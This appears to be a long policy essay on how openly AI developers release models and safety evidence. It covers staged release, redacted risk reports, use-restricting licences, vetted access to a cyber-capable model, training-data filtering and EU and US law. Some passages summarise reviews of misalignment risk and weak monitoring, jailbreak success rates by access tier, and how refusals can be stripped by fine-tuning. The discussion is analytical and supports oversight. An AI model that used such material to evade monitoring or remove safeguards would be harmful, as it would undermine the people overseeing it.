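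OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts come from the model, and that the detector classifies 95% of each kind of post correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the model's posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so people would have written more than four in five of the flagged posts.

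The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model posed little risk. The students' copy was comparable and public from August, and no wave of fake news followed, which slightly favours the second explanation. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so its history is poor evidence about what would have happened with a stronger model.

### Forty thousand molecules

Fabio Urbina and colleagues faced a more dangerous version of the same decision in 2022. They worked with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for medicines. For a conference on threats from new technology, they tested whether one of their models could design poisons. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make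 any of them.

Urbina and colleagues announced the result in a short article, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, but did not publish the molecules. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data hazard and accepted the idea hazard. This was probably the right compromise. They wrote that they had never seriously considered the danger before, and other drug designers were presumably in the same position, so the warning had value. Publishing the molecules would have added almost nothing to it. But withholding them protects mainly against people with little expertise, because a skilled chemist who knows that the experiment worked could try to repeat it. The researchers admitted that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them.

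### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

Urbina and colleagues had little commercial reason to withhold a list of poisons. When large AI companies withhold information, their commercial and safety motives are harder to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected that to change.

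One way to test a safety reason for withholding a detail is to ask who could do harm with it. A criminal can't do harm with the number of weights in GPT-4, so misuse doesn't explain why OpenAI hid it. The race that Bostrom feared might explain it, since any hint could help a rival. But a company worried about a race has a safety reason to keep the same secrets it would keep for profit, so outsiders can't infer its motive from what it hides. They can learn more from whether it publishes safety techniques that rivals could use, and whether it shows the hidden material to people who don't compete with it.

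DeepSeek made the opposite choice in January 2025. It published the weights of its R1 model together with a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason step by step. In outline, the model tries many answers to the same mathematics or programming problem, a program checks which are right, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. OpenAI had announced a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but this secrecy gave it a lead of only months.

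In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek had added details about its data and safety tests in response to the reviewers' comments. It put the cost of turning its existing base model into R1 at $294,000, but still didn't release the training data.

Publishing R1's method probably helped criminals very little, because anyone who wanted the model could download it. It was most useful to laboratories that could afford the training but hadn't worked out how to do it. These included competitors in the AI race and universities, which could now study a technique previously confined to a few companies. Publication also brought DeepSeek worldwide attention, so openness can be as self-interested as secrecy. Chinese companies may publish less if China adopts its proposed export controls on AI technology.

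### Evidence about safety that the public can't see

If Bostrom was right that openness about safety measures is good for almost everyone, companies should find it easier to publish evidence about safety than training methods. Yet Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read a fuller version prepared for reviewers.

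Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

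A careful reader of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the report, and fairly lightly, so they may have missed evidence in either direction. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing, so the public knows that the withheld examples matter, though not what they are.

Anthropic withheld more the following month. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR see extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

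This is Bostrom's argument about the race, and it exposes a gap in his classification. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research bears on safety, because the research may move too fast for people to oversee. But details of which tasks the models do well, and how Anthropic uses them, could also show a rival how to go faster. Anthropic's reason is therefore plausible on safety grounds but also serves its business, and outsiders can't tell how well it applies to each redaction without seeing the redacted text.

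Protecting a competitive advantage doesn't justify being vague about details that wouldn't help a competitor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public account of AI's research speed-up in August with the one it gave reviewers. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told reviewers that its central estimate was just below two, and that this was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was probably true, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the speed-up was 1.97 or 1.4. The more exact figure wouldn't have helped a competitor train a better model.

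The difference mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. One reason is that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public reports, which rarely include enough detail for them to copy it. Another is that scientists outside the companies might strike a different balance between safety and speed, since a catastrophe would harm them too but they would gain less from faster progress. Cotra also argues that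 if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that a company chose for being friendly.

Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time make complete openness impossible. METR's own report on the July break-in at Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Her case for openness is strongest for training and monitoring techniques that other companies could adopt to make their models safer, and weaker for details that would mainly help them build more capable models, because the danger there is that others can copy them.

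Reviewers with full access can partly make up for what redactions hide from readers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which followed an unredacted reading of an earlier report in March, assessed the redactions as well as the argument. In later work on research speed, METR also had the right to say when its conclusions depended significantly on something Anthropic had removed. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's account of what was redacted.

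Kerckhoffs would have wanted monitoring that works even when everyone knows how it works. Until a company has such monitoring, it can reasonably fix a weak point before describing it, as it can with a filter. But once Anthropic has fixed the weak points in its monitoring, it could publish the examples that worried Jurkovic and colleagues.

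## Openness with conditions

Developers have options between publishing a model without restrictions and keeping it entirely to themselves. They can publish the weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses, widen access in stages, let researchers study the model without giving them the weights, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model they release. Developers have tried all of these, with very different results.

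### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A behavioural-use licence lets others use a model but forbids listed harmful uses. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) proposed such licences to give ethical guidelines legal force. The owner of the rights in a model can decide who may copy it and on what terms, so the owner gives permission only to people who accept the restrictions. If a user breaks them, the owner can sue for breach of contract and infringement of intellectual property.

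To show that this was practical, Contractor and colleagues turned existing guidelines into clauses and wrote others based on models' known faults. For example, a weather model trained only on data from the north-eastern United States could come with a ban on forecasting anywhere else. Vague clauses don't work. The licence for JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", but most users can convince themselves that they aren't evil.

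The best-known early example is the licence for BLOOM, the language model that volunteers built in the BigScience project. BigScience (2022) wanted a licence that was open and permissive but still promoted responsible use. The licence forbids 13 uses, such as "To generate or disseminate verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others" (ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022) has the full list). Others include harassment, impersonation, medical advice, and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who shares BLOOM, alters it or offers it as an online service must impose the same restrictions on their own users. This rule also covers new models trained on BLOOM's outputs to behave like BLOOM.

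Some of these clauses mainly affect people who mean no harm. A hospital's lawyers would take the ban on medical advice seriously, while a fraudster would ignore the license. Another clause requires users to disclose when a machine wrote a text. A researcher objected on BigScience's comment page, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, that this requirement affected the entire field of linguistic steganography, which studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

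Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, found that the share of licensed models on Hugging Face using such licences rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% (41,700 models) in January 2024. Much of the growth came from high-profile models such as Stable Diffusion and the many versions people made from them. But these licences ranked only fourth by downloads, because some of the most popular models didn't use them.

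McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, looked at 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had behavioural-use licences and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The paper describes adoption of behavioural-use licences as increasing. The number of models with these licences had nearly doubled since an earlier count, to almost 80,000, but their share had halved if the two counts used the same categories.

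#### The conflict with open source

Software counts as open source only if its licence allows people to use it in any field, and the Open Source AI Definition applies the same rule to AI. The author of an open-source program can't forbid an arms manufacturer or a casino from using it. A behavioural-use licence breaks this rule even if its restrictions are reasonable.

The rule makes software easier to combine. Most software contains parts from many authors, and if one forbade military use and another forbade medical use, anyone who combined their work would have to obey both restrictions. Developers who build on several AI models already face this problem. McDuff and colleagues note that the combined work must usually follow the strictest set of restrictions, and that a developer who uses code under the GPL, a common open-source licence, may not be able to add behavioural restrictions at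 all. They recommend standard clauses, which would reduce the confusion, but restrictions on use would still conflict with the rule.

Developers have both added and removed use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues (2025) report that Stable Diffusion began with restrictions, switched to an open-source licence, and then went back to restrictions. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1, built from V3, under the MIT licence, which has no use restrictions. Ai2 first published its Dolma training dataset under a licence with restrictions. It later removed them, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on Dolma under an ordinary open-source licence.

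DeepSeek's change is the most worrying for anyone who relies on licences to prevent misuse, because R1 was the more capable model and had the less restrictive licence. Licence restrictions depend on what the developer wants at the time, and a developer that wants as many users as possible has a reason to drop them.

#### Who enforces a breach

Only the owner of the rights, or someone acting on their behalf, can enforce the licence. A person defamed by someone using BLOOM isn't a party to the licence and would normally have to rely on defamation law. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a group of more than a thousand volunteers, and it's hard to see which of them would pay for a lawsuit. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict harmful uses remotely, but nobody can do that with a copy on a private computer.

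The owner also has to discover the breach. Software can detect a particular model in a company's code, but it can't easily detect what the company does with the model. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues called tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" and noted that no court had tested the clauses. They suggest hidden marks that would identify a model or its outputs, and a public channel for complaints. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Chinese researchers who allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

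Licences do influence organisations that have lawyers and something to lose. Contractor and colleagues point out that companies review the terms of the software they use and often obey them to avoid expensive litigation. A licence can also give a hosting company a clear reason to remove a customer. These benefits are real, and a licence is easy for a developer to add. But licences do so little to stop criminals that a developer shouldn't treat one as a reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

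### Staged release and vetted users

In a staged release, the developer first tests the model privately, then gives it to a small group and watches what happens before deciding whether to let in more people. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by size, publishing smaller versions of the model before the largest one. A developer can also give early access to users who can protect everyone else. For example, if a model is good at finding security flaws, the companies that maintain browsers and operating systems can use it to fix their products before criminals get a similar model.

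A delay helps only if it's long enough for people to do something useful. Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview finds take two weeks on average to patch, and researchers customarily wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. Z.ai's partners could therefore have fixed some of the flaws they found in the first few days, but most users would have had little time to install the updates.

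Anthropic's own trial lasted much longer. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos Preview but offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the core group consisted of 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and that about 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but committed $100 million in credits to cover the cost. Willison (2026) accepted the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, although it also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity.

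#### What defenders gained

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account.

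Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched only 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

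The gap has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public figures in November, but only 217 that the company had marked as fixed. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about 4,866 of the findings, of which they had fixed only about 4%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic had begun sending some maintainers unchecked reports in bulk, which left the maintainers to check them.

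The figure of 217 greatly understates what the whole project achieved. Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws than that by May. The public ledger covers a narrower set of findings than the partners' work on their own products, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's larger figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found from April to July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of them disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so nobody outside the project knows how much safer it made the partners' software.

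Attackers had used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic. This could mean defenders fixed the important ones in time, or that most of them would never have interested an attacker. VulnCheck sells companies a service for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it has some interest in the second explanation. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the project hadn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

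#### Who was left out

Exclusion from the first group mattered most to organisations that run their own software. Everyone who installs Firefox updates benefits from Mozilla's work, but a French bank's internal payment system gets safer only if somebody scans it. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported in late April that several American banks already had the model while the rest of the industry was trying to catch up. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) had described a plan to give British banks access.

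European governments had no access either, and euro-area finance ministers met to discuss the problem. Anthropic didn't decide alone who got access. According to The Next Web, the White House spent several weeks blocking the company's proposal to add about 70 organisations. A country that relies on a foreign closed model for its defence also depends on the government of the country that controls the model.

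In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. CPO Magazine reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among those added. Choosing members by how many people an attack would affect is sensible when places are scarce, but it gives small hospitals low priority.

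Small organisations got a proper route to access in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Todd describes who can join each level and how the company used simulated attacks to test the levels' limits.

| Access | Who can have it | Result in Anthropic's attack tests |
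|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Blocked at the first prompt every time |
| Defense | Hospitals and utilities of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Blocked in 46 of 50 attempts |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | Never blocked; succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts |
| Specialized | Verified organisations that test systems such as power grids, reviewed with the US government | None reported |

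At the Red Team level, the model succeeded as often as it did with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions there, such as deploying ransomware, and monitors customers for misuse. But protection depends mostly on checking applicants properly, and someone who bought or stole an approved account would get a very capable hacking tool. A strict check keeps out more criminals, but it takes longer and favours organisations with the staff to complete it.

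In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own tests. The original Glasswing members therefore had a head start of about 20 weeks, and those who joined in June had about 12. A regional hospital that applied when the Defense level opened in October had none, because by then anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than five weeks.

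Access for vetted users still has the best record of these arrangements against misuse, since thousands of serious flaws were found while Anthropic kept control of the weights. Its weakness is that the benefit goes first to organisations that the developer knows about and its government approves of. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by opening the Defense level earlier, though each new member would have increased the risk of a leak and the number of unfixed flaws.

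### Structured access for researchers

Glasswing was for people who wanted to use a model, but researchers often want to find out what is wrong with it. In 2022, Toby Shevlane, who wrote the study on publishing risky research with Allan Dafoe, proposed structured access as an alternative to publishing models. Outsiders would use or study a model through controlled interactions, usually over the Internet, while the developer kept the weights. The developer would have to limit what people could do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it to get round those limits. An ordinary chatbot is a simple form of structured access, but it gives researchers much less access than published weights would.

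The table lists what a service would need to offer if it were to match published weights for an audit.

| What auditors can do with published weights | What the service would need to allow |
|---|---|
| Ask any question, as often as they like | Large numbers of queries, with filters and account bans switched off |
| Calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely | Gradients for any input |
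| Read and alter the model's internal activity | Auditors' own programs running beside the model |
| Train a copy on harmful examples | Fine-tuning without the usual checks on data |
| Repeat the work years later | A fixed version that stays available |

All of this is technically possible. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could also work on a developer's premises or sign legal agreements not to leak what they see. Özcan and colleagues recommend sandboxes, isolated environments where researchers can experiment on a model without getting its weights. A developer could run a sandbox for a dozen research groups at modest cost. Serving thousands of students would be much harder, because someone would have to vet them and watch for attempts to copy the model.

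Structured access can be better than published weights for audits. The developer can also give auditors training records, test results and the commercial product's filters, none of which are in the weights file. It can also let them examine a model that is too dangerous to publish.

The most serious objection is that the developer chooses its own critics. It can turn down a researcher who has embarrassed it, approve a friendly one, or delay its answer until the model is out of date. According to The Decoder, Britain was already running its own tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026, while European authorities had almost no insight into it. The developer may have had good reasons for that choice, but the Europeans had no right to an answer. The developer can also see every experiment on its servers. If it notices that an auditor is about to find a fault, it can correct that one case before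 the report comes out and say that the problem no longer exists.

Özcan and colleagues point to UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American database of genetic studies, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers. The comparison is helpful but leaves out a conflict of interest. An AI company may lose customers if a researcher finds that its model gives dangerous advice, while a biobank loses nothing when a gene is linked to heart disease. An outside committee should therefore choose the researchers, and the developer should be able to object only on specific grounds, such as a security risk. Researchers would also need a copy of the model that doesn't change, privacy for their experiments, and the right to publish. Companies have little reason to offer all of this voluntarily.

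Publishing a model's weights avoids the problem, which is a strong reason to publish models that pose little danger. For a model that could help people attack hospitals, independent structured access would give society most of the benefit of scrutiny with much less risk.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All the arrangements so far control people, but a developer can instead try to make a model that is safe to give to anyone by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, reports the most thorough public test of this idea.

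They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter first searched for terms that suggested such text. The stricter version removed every document this search flagged. The milder version passed the flagged documents to a small AI model, which classified each as dangerous or not, so that a news report wouldn't be removed just for naming a virus. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

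The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood 10,000 rounds of this training, which used 300 million tokens, roughly as much text as 2,000 books. A criminal would have to find that much text, recognise what was useful in it, and pay for the training.

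However, when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, or let a model search for it, the filtered models could still use it. Filtering therefore does more to stop people who don't know what to look for than experts who already have the relevant papers and want help understanding them. The questions were also only a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon, which nobody could responsibly test in full.

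Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the method works less well for hacking, since the filtered model kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 on the company's test. This may be because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is also about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may be better at working out what its developer removed. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effects of size and subject.

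Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest users. A vaccine laboratory that downloads a filtered model loses help with the same virology that a terrorist would want. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for approved laboratories and keep its weights private, but it would have to pay for much of the training twice.

Data filtering also conflicts with full openness about data. If a developer publishes everything it collected, including what it removed, anyone with enough computing power can train the missing knowledge back into the model. Even a list of the removed documents would give an attacker a useful reading list. A developer can safely publish the filtered data and describe the filter in general terms, but then outsiders can't fully check whether the filter removed too much. For biology, this limitation seems acceptable. Filtering is probably the best protection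 now available for an open-weight model in that field, though it can't justify publishing a model whose dangerous skills come mostly from its general ability.

### Letting test results decide

Since these methods suit different dangers, a developer could test a model first and then choose how to release it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose such a system, in which more openness requires more evidence of safety. Most models would remain freely available. If a very capable model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it or use it in a sandbox. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which could leave most of the world without access to them.

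Tiered access is more sensible than one rule for every model, because a small translation model and a model that can build attacks on browsers pose very different risks, even if people can download both. But the middle tier fails if even one approved researcher leaks the weights, because the model then becomes permanently open to everyone, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. A sandbox avoids this problem because researchers can use the model without receiving its weights, so it would usually be the better choice for a model that is too dangerous to publish.

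Size is a poor guide to which tier a model belongs in. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power language models need to reach a given ability halves about every 8.4 months. A threshold based on computing power would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, so someone has to test what models can do. The tests also need to include a version fine-tuned to be harmful, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

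Developers currently set their own thresholds, and Özcan and colleagues found no common standard. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially able to help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. The benchmarks didn't test knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but nobody had to show that before its release. Meta published Llama 4 without any public assessment under its own safety framework.

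Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and from security agencies when the information is secret. International standards bodies could take over later, but they work too slowly for now. Institutes would have less to gain from a release than developers do, and they can see evidence that a company can't. Their priorities differ from one institute to another. Britain's, for example, has concentrated on the most advanced models, and Singapore's on particular applications.

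Experts may not agree on a threshold either. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on biological risk, from the National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. An institute that relied on the National Academies report might only keep watching, when RAND's might have led it to start restricting releases.

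Evaluators must also choose whether to measure a model's absolute danger or its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what is already available. Each release raises the baseline for marginal risk. A fixed threshold for absolute danger avoids this problem, but it could stop a careful developer from publishing a model that adds almost no risk beyond that of a careless rival's existing model. An institute could use a fixed threshold to decide when a model needs a full review, and then consider in the review what people can already get elsewhere.

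GLM-5.3 would have been a good test of such a system. US government evaluators published their assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out, so it could inform defenders but not affect the release. To influence Z.ai's decision, they would have needed the model before its release, and Z.ai would have needed a reason to listen to a foreign government that restricts China's access to chips. Chinese evaluators might have had more influence, but other countries would have had to trust their result.

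Setting any threshold also means judging whose risk counts. A hospital in Kenya could lose a useful free model because of a danger that mainly worries American banks, or suffer an attack because an institute in Beijing or Washington set the threshold too high. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they can't decide for other people how much danger is acceptable. Institutes should therefore publish their thresholds and reasons before they test a model, and let people outside the few countries that build advanced AI help set them.

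## What the law asks of open and closed developers

Özcan and colleagues want governments to help decide how openly developers may release powerful models, but the European Union, the United States and China have not adopted their tiered system. European law gives open-source developers fewer duties unless their models are very powerful. The American government has mostly left the choice to developers. The Chinese government encourages open releases but could stop them.

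### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Most of these duties are in Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes from the original. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their model has "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models.

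| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents, including test results, for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
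| Notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and share the model. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if companies with many users need a separate licence, as they did for Meta's Llama models. A behavioural-use licence might also fail, since it restricts use. The developer may still check users' identities for safety reasons, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that a developer that makes money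 from the model can't claim the exemption.

The Act sets a much lower standard for open source than the Open Source Initiative does. A developer can qualify without publishing its training code, and it need only summarise its data. The exemption is based on the idea that open-source models already tend to be transparent. Their weights are public, but the weights don't contain the test results that a regulator might want to see. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below average in the 2025 transparency index, so the Act may excuse some developers from documentation on the assumption that they are transparent when they aren't. Its approach to copyright is better justified. Slaughter and May report that the copyright duties still apply because an open model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data.

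#### When the exemption ends

According to ai-act-law.eu, the Act presumes that a model has the high capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token. Ai2's largest Olmicro model, with 2.7 billion weights and 5.27 trillion training tokens, would have needed about 8.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights at a time, so it would pass the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens.

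According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security, even if the models are open-source. The Act doesn't forbid them to publish the weights. But a developer can't easily show that it is managing the risks of a model whose safeguards anyone can remove, so these duties may discourage some open releases.

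The threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it, though experts and EU governments had asked it to. Raising the threshold would reserve the category for exceptional models. But if the computing power needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, as Kembery's source estimated, a developer can now match a 2023 model with about a twentieth of the computation. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would therefore have to fall. The Commission has to decide which purpose matters more before it can choose a better number.

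People who alter someone else's model can also become providers under the Act. According to CADE, the guidelines suggest this is likely if the alteration takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so people who do it will rarely have a provider's duties.

### Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes

The Act has a separate exemption for AI systems, the finished products that people build from models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act doesn't apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. The exemption therefore covers an open-source spelling checker but not an open-source system that rejects loan applications.

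The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and added two bans, which took effect on 2 December. They prohibit systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the bans if it intends its system for that purpose, or if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Users break them only if they use a system in order to make this material.

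A company that advertised an undressing app would fail the first test. The second test is harder to apply to open systems, because it covers only outcomes that don't require "significant technical modification". Suppose a developer publishes an image generator that refuses to undress people, and a user removes the refusals in ten minutes with a free program. If that counts as a significant modification, the developer has probably done enough. Otherwise, it may need a protection that is harder to remove, such as leaving sexual images out of the training data. The regulation's introduction lists cleaning the data, training models to refuse, filters and monitoring as possible measures. It also says that the steps a provider should take after someone gets round its safeguards depend partly on how it distributed the system, for example as an open-source release.

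A developer that publishes only weights might also argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. An essay in Lawfare points out that under the AI Act a model is only one component of an AI system. Whoever adds an interface and offers the result to the public would then be the provider.

A company that makes a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. People who publish open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so open developers have less protection than they may expect. It's unclear how a bank could reach a written agreement with a developer whose model it downloaded. The July amendment added fines for breaching the written-agreement rule, but delayed most rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

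### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of whether to restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out the study and in July 2024 reported too little evidence to justify restrictions. The NTIA recommended that the US government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

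In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which set export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew it in November 2026, noting that the government had never enforced it.

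President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to openness than the NTIA, which had treated open weights mainly as a possible risk to watch. The plan described open models as valuable for innovation and for America's position in the world, and promised a supportive environment for them, but it left each developer to decide whether to publish.

That became awkward when the best open models were Chinese. In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. The industry letter of July 2026 responded to this talk. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not added Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports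 to listed foreign organisations, over the distillation allegations. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025. Zhou expected narrower measures, such as support for American open models and bans on government purchases of Chinese ones.

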